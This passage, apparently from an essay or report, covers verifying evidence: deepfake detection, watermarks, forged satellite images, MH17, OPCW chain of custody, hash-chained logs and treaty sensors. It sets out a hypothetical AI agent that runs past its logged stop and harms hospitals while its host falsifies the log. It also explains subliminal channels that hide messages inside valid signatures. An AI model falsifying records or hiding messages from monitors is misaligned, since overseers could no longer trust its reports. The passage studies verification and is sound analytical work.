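Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, built a test closer to those conditions. They collected 10,000 videos, about 70% of them AI-generated or AI-altered, including scenes of war and crime, and simulated reposting them on platforms such as WhatsApp and TikTok. They then tested 18 detectors, allowing each to wrongly flag 1% of the real videos. The best, WaveRep, caught 14% of the fakes, and only one other detector caught more than 4%.

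At that setting, an alarm from WaveRep has a likelihood ratio of about 14 in favour of the video being fake, so it is worth following up. When WaveRep raises no alarm, the ratio is 0.86 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.87, which is too close to 1 to offer much reassurance that the video is real.

People did no better in the same study, where 225 volunteers labelled 22 of the clips as real or AI-generated and were right 54.7% of the time. Labelling every clip AI-generated would have been right 54.5% of the time. The AI specialists among the volunteers were no more accurate than the undergraduates. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) found that people spotted 52.6% of AI-generated videos of one person speaking, such as official statements.

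Still images are easier to check, but this advantage is shrinking. Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication*, tested 20 detectors on images from ten generators. The best detector available at each generator's release was 99.5% accurate on images from 2022 generators but 76% accurate on those from 2026. When the researchers made tiny changes to the images to fool the detectors, accuracy fell below 2% for all 20. A state that forges evidence for a dispute with another state would have the skill to make such changes.

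Commercial detection tools also mislabel genuine pictures as AI-generated. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) reports that the rating company NewsGuard gave five popular tools 15 real photographs related to the Iran war. Ten of the 75 verdicts were wrong, six of them from a single tool. Another tool, Sightengine, made no mistakes on the real pictures, but it recognised only five of 15 that NewsGuard had heavily altered with AI. When Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video from a café to disprove rumours of his death, X users circulated a detector's verdict that it was 96.9% likely to be AI-generated. Other pictures of the café confirmed that the video was real.

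A watermark is a signal that the maker of a generator deliberately adds to everything the generator produces, so that checkers don't have to guess from traces. Google's SynthID puts an invisible pattern into images, audio and video, which a matching detector looks for. *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google DeepMind's paper on the system, describes tests under 30 kinds of image change, with the detector generally set to a false alarm rate of 0.1% across the worst of them. A clear positive is therefore strong evidence that an AI tool made or changed at least part of the picture. It does not prove that the picture misleads, because somebody may only have used the tool to brighten a real photograph.

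Asking a chatbot for a SynthID result can introduce errors. In January, The Intercept (2026) gave Gemini a doctored White House photograph of a woman crying. Gemini first reported that Google's AI had altered the picture, then that it was authentic, and in a third test that Google's AI had not made it. In July, Lead Stories (2026) noticed that Gemini was repeating the SynthID result for the first file in a conversation when asked about later ones. Investigators should use the dedicated detector and record the result.

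Failing to find a SynthID watermark is much weaker evidence than finding one, and it does not show that a camera took the picture. Eurovision News Spotlight (2026) found that SynthID could miss a photograph of a screen displaying a Google-made image, and warned that heavy compression or editing may weaken the signal. OpenAI now adds SynthID to its images too, but its older images lack it, and Meta uses a different watermark. Anyone can also download an open-weight generator and run it without a watermark.

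### Fake satellite pictures and missing real ones

Satellite images can be forged, despite their reputation for being difficult to fake. During the 2026 war, the Tehran Times, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted fake "before and after" satellite images of an American radar in Qatar that an Iranian drone had supposedly destroyed. The post drew more than 950,000 views.

The site was really a US naval base in Bahrain. De Graaf (2026), in DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict*, matched the "before" picture to a Google Earth image from February 2025, including the positions of the vehicles. In the "after" picture, buildings had changed shape. Summers ran it through Google's detector, which found a SynthID watermark. As with the Evin clip, the fake showed a place that had really been attacked. Iran had hit the base, and genuine satellite images showed damage there, but the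 details differed from those in the fake.

Another forger set up an X account in the name of MizarVision, a Chinese satellite intelligence company, and posted imagery of burning oil tanks in Qatar. The tanks were real, but the columns of smoke were nearly identical, as if copied and pasted. The company said it had no account on X.

The best way to expose a picture like this is to find a genuine one of the same place taken at the same time. Many genuine images were available early in the war. Planet Labs, a San Francisco company, has more than 200 satellites and photographs most of the Earth's land every day. According to CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026), journalists used commercial images, many of them Planet's, to document damage to American bases and the strike on the school in Minab.

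Satellite images of the region then became harder to get. On 6 March Planet put a four-day delay on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones, and five days later it extended the delay to two weeks and added Iran. On 4 April it told customers it would withhold images of the region indefinitely, going back to 9 March, because the US government had asked all satellite imagery companies to do so (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). Vantor, formerly Maxar, said the government had not contacted it and that its restrictions followed its own long-standing policy.

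Planet said it wanted to keep its images from helping attacks on the US and its allies. That concern is reasonable, but Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies told CJR that a two-week delay would already have addressed it. He suspected that the real reason was to prevent embarrassing discoveries. Washington can order American operators to withhold images but has never formally done so. In this case it only had to ask, perhaps because the government is these companies' largest customer. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet was restoring its service, but Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) described access as only partly restored in late November.

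Reporters at the Washington Post got around the restriction by starting with satellite pictures of damaged American bases that Iranian media had published. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) says the reporters worked out the locations of 128 of these pictures and checked 109 against images from Sentinel-2, a European civilian satellite system. They also compared the Iranian pictures with older Planet images. They found damage to 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 US sites, far more than Washington had acknowledged. Iran had a strong reason to exaggerate the damage, but it did not control the European satellites. Those satellites have much lower resolution, and CJR notes that recent Planet images would have allowed the reporters to be more precise and more confident.

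A verifier that relied on companies in a single country could lose its supply of images in the same way, at the request of a government that is a party to the dispute. According to a former US official cited by Militarnyi, Chinese companies soon offered images of the places that American companies had stopped covering. The parties to an agreement would be wise to arrange for imagery from several countries in advance.

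### Flight MH17

The hardest cases are when governments with a stake in the outcome supply evidence on both sides. On 17 July 2014, a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army. All 298 people on board died. Ukraine and Russia blamed each other, and both countries had Buk missiles, the type that hit the aircraft.

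People in the area had posted videos and photographs of a truck carrying a Buk launcher through separatist-held towns. Ukraine's security service published intercepted phone calls in which separatists talked about a Buk. Russia dismissed this material as fabricated. In September 2018 its defence ministry said the videos contained errors of perspective, and presented records that supposedly showed the missile had gone to a Ukrainian unit in 1986.

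Four days after MH17 crashed, Russia's defence ministry published satellite images that seemed to show Ukrainian launchers away from their base on 17 July. The investigative group Bellingcat first tried to discredit them with error level analysis, which looks for uneven compression in a file, but image specialists objected that the method could not support such a conclusion. Bellingcat then obtained a commercial satellite image of the base taken on 17 July, and the vegetation in it did not match the Russian picture. This was much better evidence, since anyone could buy the image and repeat the comparison. Russia had also claimed that radar showed a Ukrainian military jet near MH17, but the radar data it released in 2016 showed no such aircraft.

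A Dutch court tried four men in their absence. On 17 November 2022 it convicted three of them, Igor Girkin, Sergey Dubinsky and Leonid Kharchenko, of murder and sentenced them to life in prison. It found that a Buk missile had been launched from a farm field near Pervomaiskyi, in separatist territory.

The intercepts were open to doubt because they came from the intelligence service of Ukraine, which was at war with the suspects' side, but the court could check them against other evidence. Phone mast data placed the speakers' phones along the route they described, and videos and photographs showed the launcher on the same route. Satellite images showed that part of the field had changed after the launch. Investigators also recovered two bow-tie-shaped metal fragments, characteristic of one type of Buk warhead, one of them from the body of a crew member. Anyone who forged the calls would also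 have had to forge the other evidence and make it all consistent.

Even with this evidence, the court could not establish who had pressed the button. It acquitted the fourth man, Oleg Pulatov, because it could not show that he had contributed to the use of the missile. American officials said soon after the crash that their satellites had detected the launch, but the United States never published the images.

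In May 2025 the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, decided that Russia had broken its duty not to use weapons against civil aircraft. In July the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the destruction of the aircraft. Eleven years after the aircraft was destroyed, the evidence had persuaded the judges and most of the governments on the council, but Russia still rejected both findings and appealed against the aviation ruling to the International Court of Justice.

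### AI from the outside

Some facts about AI can be checked in much the same way. Large data centres take months or years to build, and satellite images can show the walls, power lines and cooling equipment being added. The research group Epoch AI combines these images with building permits to estimate how much power the largest data centres can use.

Heat can reveal whether equipment is running. In 2025 the mayor of Memphis said that only 15 of the gas turbines at a data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI were switched on. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the turbines, then published thermal images in which 33 of them were hot. The group had an interest in the outcome, as Ukraine did with its intercepts, but someone else could have repeated the check from another aircraft with a thermal camera.

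Overhead images show little about what a data centre's computers are doing. A data centre that is training a new model may look the same as one that is running an existing model for customers. Outsiders may also miss chips in an ordinary warehouse, or a large computing job split between several sites.

Incidents are even harder to verify. Footage, debris and satellite images might show that a drone struck a fishing boat, where it happened and whose drone it was. They would rarely show whether an operator ordered the strike or the software chose the target, because the drone could fly the same path either way. In the MH17 case, intercepted phone calls helped link the missile to the people behind it. An AI agent can act without making calls that investigators could intercept, and the host keeps its logs.

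## Chain of custody for samples and files

If the host hands over its logs, anyone who relies on them later will want to know whether someone altered them on the way. Chain of custody is the record of who held an item, and how they protected it, from collection to analysis. With a good record, an investigator can show that the soil a laboratory tested is the soil an inspector collected, or that the file an expert examined is the file a detective copied.

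A chain-of-custody record starts at collection, so it gives no information about what happened before then. If someone pours a nerve agent on the ground on Monday and inspectors collect the soil on Tuesday, a flawless chain of custody only makes the planted evidence more persuasive. A missing chain also does not prove that an item is fake. A letter found in an attic may be authentic even if nobody knows who had it for the past fifty years.

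### How the OPCW handles a sample

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the treaty that bans chemical weapons. In its standard procedure, its own inspectors collect the sample, film the collection, write down the place and time, and close the container with a seal that breaks visibly if anybody opens it. They guard the sample until they hand it to the OPCW's laboratory, where chemists check the seals against the paperwork before breaking them.

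The chemists divide the sample into portions called splits and seal each one. The treaty requires at least two outside laboratories to analyse the sample. The OPCW designates these laboratories based on regular proficiency tests. It also sends them decoys, without revealing which vials are which. The decoys include matrix blanks, which are the same kind of material as the sample, such as clean soil, without the chemical in question, and control samples, which are the same material with a known chemical added. If a laboratory reports sarin in the blank, its equipment is probably contaminated. If it finds nothing in the control, its failure to find anything in the real sample means little.

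Suppose each laboratory wrongly finds sarin in one clean sample out of 200 (an invented figure). If their errors are independent, both will wrongly find it in only one clean sample out of 40,000. But if somebody added sarin to the soil before the chemists divided it, both laboratories will correctly report sarin. The second laboratory therefore helps confirm that the sample contains sarin, but adds no evidence about where the sarin came from.

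### Ghouta, 2013

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, in the suburbs of Damascus. A UN team with experts from the OPCW and the World Health Organization had arrived in the city three days earlier to investigate other allegations, but did not reach the first site until 26 August. It worked during daily five-hour ceasefires. According to the United Nations (2013), the team had two hours in Moadamiyah, where a sniper fired on its convoy that day, and five and a half hours in Zamalka and Ein Tarma.

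Before the team went out, its chemists prepared the solvent wipes for taking samples, sealed them in clean vials and filmed the whole process, which made it harder to claim later that the sarin had come from the wipes. At least one inspector kept hold of the samples from collection until the team was back at its office. On 31 August the team handed them to OPCW laboratory staff at Rotterdam airport while Syrian representatives watched, so the Syrian government could hardly allege that the samples were switched at the handover.

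The laboratories found sarin, or chemicals left over from its production or breakdown, in most of the 30 environmental samples. Blood and urine tests showed that almost all of the 34 survivors tested had been exposed to sarin. The team concluded that its samples gave "clear and convincing evidence" of rockets containing sarin.

That still left at least five days before collection, in areas the opposition controlled. An appendix to the UN report notes that many people had walked over the sites, and that some arrived with suspected munitions while the inspectors were working, a sign that people were moving evidence and perhaps manipulating it. Sealing the samples could not fix this. The blood and urine samples were much more helpful. Faking those results would have meant poisoning dozens of people with sarin, so they make a staged scene very hard to believe. They do not show what share of residents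 the gas reached, because the team had picked survivors who had clear symptoms or could describe the attack well.

The team's task was to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, and it did not name a culprit. President Putin of Russia, Syria's ally, had already written that nobody doubted the use of poison gas, and blamed the rebels. (Custody was not the main issue in the later dispute over an attack in Douma either.)

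The same mission also had to deal with samples that the Syrian government had collected. Its final report (United Nations, 2013) covered 16 alleged incidents, including a government claim that gas had injured its soldiers in Jobar on 24 August. The government supplied blood that it had taken from the soldiers that day and kept for weeks. Despite this gap in custody, the mission authenticated the samples by using DNA to confirm whose blood it was. The blood tested positive for signs of sarin. But the mission had no environmental samples from the scene with a proper chain of custody, and said it could not link the victims to the alleged attack and place.

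### Samples from one side of a war

In 2013 an OPCW spokesman, Michael Luhan, said that the organisation would only ever test samples that its own inspectors had gathered. But between November 2024 and June 2025 it published three reports on a total of 19 samples that Ukraine had collected near the front line. Ukraine said they came from attacks with riot-control agents such as tear gas, which police may use but the treaty forbids as a method of warfare.

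The third report concerns an incident on 28 February 2025 near the village of Mariivka. Ukrainian border guards told the OPCW that they had shot at an approaching drone, which crashed and caught fire, and that they found two gas grenades with it. One guard photographed the wreck on a service phone about 45 minutes later. The next day, state security investigators filmed themselves with several cameras at once as they collected the grenades, drone, soil and plants. They also took comparison samples about 15 metres away and supplied hashes for the cameras' memory cards.

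The OPCW's team became involved only later. It checked the Ukrainian seals, added its own packaging and seals, and interviewed six people with only an interpreter present. Two designated laboratories then found the tear gas CS or related chemicals in both grenades. The comparison plants were clean, but one laboratory found a very low level of CS in the comparison soil.

The Ghouta report refers to "samples we have collected", but the OPCW's reports on Ukraine use different wording. In the *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit on the Activities Carried Out* (2025), the team "received" samples and could "corroborate that, as reported by Ukraine", the chain of custody had been maintained. The OPCW (2025) used the same wording for nine samples in February 2025, and the OPCW (2024) described the first three as samples that Ukraine "had in its custody". The words "as reported by Ukraine" refer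 to the part of the chain that no inspector saw.

The OPCW also stressed that its first report did not seek to identify the source of the chemical (The Moscow Times, 2024). Its second report did not identify who was responsible, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*. Ukraine's delegation blames Russia and counts more than 12,500 incidents, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session*.

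Nothing in the third report suggests that Ukraine staged the scene, and the witnesses, phone messages and videos were consistent with one another. But all of them came from one side, and CS is a weaker clue than sarin because police forces in many countries stock it. The team also verified the digital files by analysing their metadata, but this is weak evidence, since free software can change the date and place stored in a photograph.

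### From a copied disk to a public log

Investigators collect digital files by copying them. An investigator who receives a server's disk connects it through a device that blocks any writing to it, then makes a forensic copy, which reproduces every bit, including deleted data that hasn't been overwritten. She hashes the disk and the copy, checks that the hashes match, and enters the hash in the custody record. Analysts work on further copies, and an access log records who opened each one and when. If anyone alleges tampering, investigators can determine whether a file has changed by hashing it again and comparing the result with the recorded hash, whereas a broken seal on a physical sample shows only that someone may have interfered with it.

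This works only if the hash itself is safe. A dishonest investigator could alter the file, calculate a new hash and write that in the record. A trusted timestamp makes this harder. The investigator sends the hash to an outside time-stamping authority, which adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it. The authority never sees the file, but anyone can check that the file existed by that time.

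A file may be much older than its timestamp. To rule this out, its maker can include something that nobody could have known earlier, such as that day's newspaper in a photograph or a random number that a public body has just published.

A corrupt authority could still backdate its signature. One remedy is a public append-only log, a list that anyone can read and that its operator can only add to. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until only one hash, the root, remains. Changing any old entry would change the root, so a reader who has kept yesterday's root can demand proof that today's list contains all of yesterday's entries. Proving that an entry is in a log of about a million takes only 20 hashes. The operator might show different lists to different readers, so readers have to compare their roots.

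### Preserving what is online

Open-source investigators seldom have the original disk and often work from online posts that the author could delete at any time. Under the Berkeley Protocol, which the UN's human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley published in 2020, investigators should save the web address, the page's source code, an image of the full page and any embedded media, along with comments and other context. They should also record who collected the material, when and from what IP address, and hash all of it. They should keep one copy untouched as evidence and work on others.

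An investigator who does this can prove what was on a page at 21:10 on a given evening, even after the page is gone. But the video may have passed through a dozen accounts by then, and many platforms strip the camera's metadata on upload, so the protocol treats verification as a separate task.

### American courts

US federal courts set a low bar for authenticating evidence. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party claims. Testimony from someone who knows the item is usually enough.

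Since 2017, the rules have allowed a written certificate to replace that witness for some digital evidence. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic system, such as an automatic server log, if a qualified person certifies that the system produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, if a qualified person certifies the copying process, normally by comparing hashes. The opponent can still argue that the contents are false. A perfect copy of the log with the false stopping time would qualify under Rule 902(14).

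Two proposals would add rules for AI. Rule 707 covers output that everybody knows came from AI, such as a program's finding that a million lines of server logs contain signs of a break-in. The first version, which the judiciary published in August 2025, would have required a party offering such a finding without an expert witness to show that the finding met the reliability standards for expert testimony. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) received more than 70 written comments. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule so that a party would ordinarily have to supply an expert, but it put off publishing the new version until specialists had examined it.

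Proposed Rule 901(c) on deepfakes would work in two steps. A party that alleges AI fabrication would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item was more likely than not authentic. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's texts, wants to list facts that could support the first step, including gaps in custody and a missing original file.

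Neither the deepfake rule, Rule 901(c), nor the rule on machine-generated evidence is in force. Furman (2026) explained in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the committee he chairs saw no present need for the deepfake rule and was preparing a text to hold in reserve. The committee heard a panel on deepfakes in Boston on 15 October, and Brinsa afterwards described Rule 901(c) as an unapproved working draft. Law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes, in an abstract that appears in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, that the federal proposal on machine-generated evidence did not survive public comment. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

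The committee's caution rests partly on a survey in which only 15 of the 931 participating federal judges reported a deepfake challenge to a photograph, video or recording. Brinsa objects that such a survey cannot count fakes that nobody challenged. One judge's answer revealed a Texas case in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material and prosecutors obtained an indictment based on it. Nobody has established whether AI was involved. Even perfect custody from the day the informant handed over the material would not have exposed the fabrication.

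A foreign government that doubts a host's log would also find the first step of Rule 901(c) hard to meet. The government would have to point to something wrong with the file, but the host would hold the backups and access records that might reveal the problem.

### Evidence without an original

Each analysis of soil from Ghouta used up some of the sample, which nobody could replace. A server log, by contrast, can exist in any number of identical copies, so there is little point in guarding one as the original. The danger is that the log will be changed or lost before anyone asks for it, because an administrator can edit it in seconds and many systems routinely delete old entries.

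In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to check that a website is genuine. The intruder created hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google that somebody then used to spy on people in Iran. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found that DigiNotar had kept most of its logs on the same servers the intruder had taken over, and that someone had tampered with the logs. It warned that a lack of suspicious entries therefore proved nothing. Google engineers later designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public append-only logs, and the main browsers now expect new certificates to appear in them.

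Model weights are easy to hash. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and a fast computer can hash that in less than an hour. If the result matches the hash from an earlier test, every weight is the same, though the host may still have other models or copies that it hasn't declared. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because any change to the weights produces a completely different hash. The host may have rounded the weights to save memory, which may hardly affect how the model behaves, or given the model extra training that teaches it to attack hospitals.

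### Lodging hashes early

The best protection against rewriting is to fix the record before anyone has a motive to change it. A host can chain its log entries together, so that each hash depends on the one before:

new hash = hash of (previous hash + new entry)

The latest hash then covers the whole log up to that point. The host could deposit this hash every hour with a third party, such as a foreign regulator or a public append-only log.

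In the example of the AI agent that ran until 15:30 although its log recorded a stop at 14:02, the company lodges a hash of the log at 15:00. Nobody there yet knows that anything is wrong, so the log still shows the agent at work. At 17:00 the hospitals report that their computers have failed. If the company then changes the stopping time to 14:02, the log will no longer match the 15:00 hash. For the false time to match, somebody would have had to enter it by 15:00, before knowing that anyone would ask. If the company lodged hashes only once a month, it might have weeks to alter the log before lodging the next hash.

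A company could file hashes of two different logs and later produce whichever log suited it. To prevent this, an agreement would have to name a single registry, require one entry per machine per hour, and make the company explain any gap. If the company hashes its log lines into a Merkle tree, as public logs do, it can later disclose one line and prove that it was in the original log without revealing the rest.

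A log can be false even when its hash has been lodged. The host can set its software to leave out certain actions, or run the agent on an unregistered machine. Early hashing is therefore much better at exposing the cover-up of an accident than at exposing a planned violation.

Outside records expose some of these lies. If a hospital's firewall recorded 40 connections from the agent, and the same 40 appear in a log that the host submitted before it saw the firewall's data, those entries are probably accurate. But a careful host would expect the hospital to have that data, so it would log the connections truthfully and lie only about what happened on its own machines, such as who told the agent to make them.

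## Signing data at the sensor

A verifier would depend less on the host's logs if it could put its own measuring device on the host's premises. In the early 1970s, while discussing a treaty to ban all nuclear tests, the United States considered placing seismometers in the Soviet Union to detect underground explosions too small to pick up from abroad. But the Soviets could have tampered with the readings in transit, and they had reason to suspect that the Americans would use the sensors to spy. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons lab, spent much of the next two decades working on how both sides could trust the same data.

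### What each side needed

Burying the sensor would deal with the crudest tampering. Anderson (2020), in *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, describes seismometers in a steel tube, inside a drill hole that workers then fill with concrete. Anyone digging towards them would shake them and so give the game away. Protecting the data was harder. Simmons, in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, discusses demands from both sides that come down to four:

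1. The host cannot forge or alter a reading, or send an old one again, without the verifier noticing.
2. The host can read everything the sensor sends, so the verifier cannot use it for spying.
3. The verifier cannot invent a reading that shows a violation.
4. Third parties can check for themselves that a reading is genuine.

### Why a shared key fails

When Simmons began, the only ciphers he had used the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. The sensor could use a key it shared with the verifier to compute a short code from each reading, now called a message authentication code, and attach it to the reading. Anyone who changed the reading without knowing the key would have to guess the new code. With a 64-bit code, the chance of guessing right is about one in 18 billion billion.

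Without the key, a host could see the readings but could not check the codes, each of which might have been 64 bits of encrypted intelligence. Giving the host the key let it check the codes, but also let it make valid ones for false readings.

In 1972 Simmons and two colleagues found a compromise. The verifier would keep the key secret while the sensor was using it, then give it to the host and switch to a new one. The host could then recalculate the old codes and confirm that they contained no hidden message. To hide a message in a code, the verifier would have needed a key that turned the reading into exactly that message, and finding one was as hard as forgery was for the host. By changing keys often, the two sides could cut the host's wait to little more than the time of a signal's round trip by satellite.

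This still could not persuade anyone else, because the verifier knew the key and could have made a valid code for an explosion that never happened. The host could accuse it of having done so. Simmons thought the compromise good enough if the verifier meant to respond alone, as the United States did in 1962 when it resumed atmospheric tests after the Soviet Union had broken a moratorium. If the United States wanted the United Nations to act, it would need evidence that it could not have forged itself.

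### Signatures in a chain

Digital signatures, which cryptographers developed later in the 1970s, let the host and any third party check a reading without being able to forge one. The sensor keeps the secret key and erases it if anyone tampers with the sensor. The host can briefly hold each message to check that it contains only the reading, the station's number, the time and a running count before releasing it. The time and the count stop the host from passing off last week's quiet recording as new.

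But somebody has to make the secret key. If American engineers load it into the sensor, they may keep a copy and use it to sign fake data showing an explosion. A government could also disown a genuine reading by claiming that an official who knew the key had defected. Anderson describes one answer, in which the sensor generates its own key after both sides have sealed the device.

Simmons proposed chaining several signatures together. The verifier, the host and a third party, such as an international body, each build a signing unit with its own secret key and put it in the borehole. The first unit signs the reading, and each of the others signs the output of the unit before it. Everyone has all three public keys and accepts a message only if every signature is valid.

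The host knows that nobody can frame it, because a forger would need the key inside the host's own unit. The verifier can rely on its own unit in the same way. The host cannot disown an incriminating reading by publishing its key and claiming that anyone could have signed, because the verifier's and third party's keys are still secret. If the host and the third party conspire, they cannot deceive the verifier, but the verifier may no longer be able to convince outsiders.

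In his later summary of this work, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons wrote that "a complete technical solution is in hand". This was true under his assumptions that a suitable sensor already existed and that the parties could cheat only by manipulating its data.

For AI, much of the difficulty lies in that assumption. The closest equivalent to the buried seismometer may be a sealed electricity meter on a data centre's supply line. It measures something physical, and its readings are simple enough for the host to check. It would show how hard the machines were working but not what they were working on. A device that signed a record of an AI agent's actions would have to learn about those actions from software, probably the host's, and would sign a false stopping time as readily as a true one. (Chips that sign statements about the software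 they are running are an attempt to close this gap.)

### Hidden messages in valid signatures

With signatures, the host can decrypt every message and check that it contains only the agreed reading. But Simmons discovered that the verifier could still send out hidden information.

Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, gave an example in which a sensor hides one bit in a reading. The sensor has two secret keys, but the host believes it has only one. One key encrypts the reading "quiet" as 4471 and the other encrypts it as 9026 (the numbers are made up). The sensor sends 4471 to signal 0 to the verifier and 9026 to signal 1. The verifier knows both secret keys, so it can encrypt "quiet" with each and see which version arrived. The public key turns both versions back into "quiet", so the host sees the same reading either way. Simmons called this a subliminal channel,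 and showed that detecting one can be as hard as breaking the cipher.

The idea came from a plan to count missiles. In 1978 the United States was considering moving a limited number of Minuteman missiles at random among 1,000 silos, so that the Soviet Union could not destroy them all in a first strike. A Soviet device in each silo would report whether the silo held a missile without revealing which silo it was. Anderson points out that ten hidden bits would have been enough to reveal the location, since ten bits can distinguish 1,024 places. The United States never carried out the plan. ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports a reader's suspicion that Simmons confused the Minuteman with the MX Peacekeeper missile, but the mathematics is the same for either one.

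Ordinary signature schemes can carry much longer hidden messages. In the ElGamal scheme, one of Simmons's examples, everyone knows a prime number p and a number ω. The sensor's secret key is u, and its public key is k = ω^u (mod p), meaning the remainder after dividing by p. To sign a message m, the sensor picks a random number r, calculates x = ω^r (mod p), and finds the y that satisfies

m = ux + ry (mod p − 1)

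The signature is the pair (x, y), and anyone can check it by confirming that

k^x · x^y = ω^m (mod p)

With p = 23, ω = 5 and u = 3, k is 10. For the message 12, choosing r = 7 gives the signature (17, 7), and r = 9 gives (11, 5). Both are valid because both sides of the check equal 18 in each case. A verifier who knows u can solve the signing equation for r, so the sensor can use the hidden message as r instead of choosing r at random. A real p has hundreds of digits, so the hidden message can be long, and the host sees only numbers that look random.

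Anyone who can read this channel also knows the signing key and could forge signatures. That would deter many users, but it would matter little to a verifier that had built the sensor itself. A slower method, which does not require sharing the key, has the sensor try different values of r until ten agreed bits of the signature match the hidden message. This takes about 1,000 attempts on average.

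*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) estimates that the most popular signature schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits in each signature. A device in a data centre that signed once a second could leak about two megabytes a day. At that rate, a two-terabyte model would take more than 2,500 years to steal, but the 256-bit key to an encrypted disk would take two seconds. A host with such a device on its premises should therefore worry most about passwords and keys.

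One remedy is a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message, as some forms of the widely used RSA scheme do. Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, proposed another, in which the host helps make the signature. The sensor commits to a random number by sending it in encrypted form, the host replies with its own random number, and the signature must use the product of the two, so neither side can control the result. Desmedt warned that a sensor could still leak information by slightly varying when it sends its messages. The host could block that by storing the messages and passing them on at fixed times.

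### The nuclear-test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has not entered into force, but the organisation preparing for it, the CTBTO in Vienna, already runs a monitoring network. The full design has 170 seismic stations and 151 other facilities that detect sound waves in the air and sea or sample the air for radioactive material (Pérez Campos, 2025, *Sustainment of the International Monitoring System*). By September 2025, 307 of the 321 facilities were collecting data and sending 36 gigabytes a day to Vienna, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years*.

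A Sandia paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), recommended public-key methods for a treaty with many members. With shared keys, every government that wanted to check the data would have needed a key that also let it forge them.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how the system works. The equipment sits in a locked vault, cabinet or building with a switch that detects intrusion, and seismic stations report its state with their readings. A security token at each station generates the keys. The station's operator sends the public key to a certificate authority, which issues a certificate linking the key to the station. The station then signs each block of data, and the data centre in Vienna and national data centres check the signatures. Revocation lists record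 the dates for which each certificate is valid. If a signature fails, the Vienna centre does not use the data to detect events.

Stations also check signatures on the commands they receive. Otherwise an intruder could order a station to calibrate itself during an explosion.

The arrangement requires more trust in the host than Simmons's chain did. Local institutions run most stations, and governments nominate people for the CTBTO's courses on managing the keys (CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, on the latest course, in April 2026). Someone with a legitimate reason to enter the vault could disconnect the seismometer and feed a recording to the signing equipment, and the signatures would be valid. The intrusion switch would show that the vault had been open, but the vault also has to be open for repairs, so this wouldn't prove tampering.

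Analysts guard against this by watching for sudden changes in a station's background noise and comparing its signals with those from the rest of the network. The first waves from an explosion travel at roughly eight kilometres a second, so they reach a station 800 kilometres away after about 100 seconds and one 1,600 kilometres away after about 200. If a host erased an explosion from its own station's record or invented one, the record would not match those of neighbouring stations. Very small events, such as those in China in 2020 that governments still dispute, reach fewer stations, so analysts have fewer records to compare.

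### Would signed cameras end forgery?

Camera makers now sell something like Simmons's sensor to the public. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching a signed record to a picture or video. The record contains a hash of the content and can include the time, the device and any later edits. A certificate links the signing key to its holder.

If every camera worked this way, the argument goes, people could believe signed footage and ignore the rest. The argument needs four premises:

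1. Only the camera has its secret key.
2. The camera signs only what comes through its lens.
3. The scene in front of the lens is real.
4. Nobody can make a valid signature without the key.

A camera's signing key does not always stay secret. In 2011 ElcomSoft, a Russian software company, extracted the key from a Nikon camera that used an earlier authentication system and signed doctored pictures with it. Nikon's own software accepted the pictures as genuine. The owner of a camera can take it apart at leisure, and a government can do so in a well-equipped laboratory. A government might not need to take a camera apart if it could pressure a company on its territory into certifying one that did not exist.

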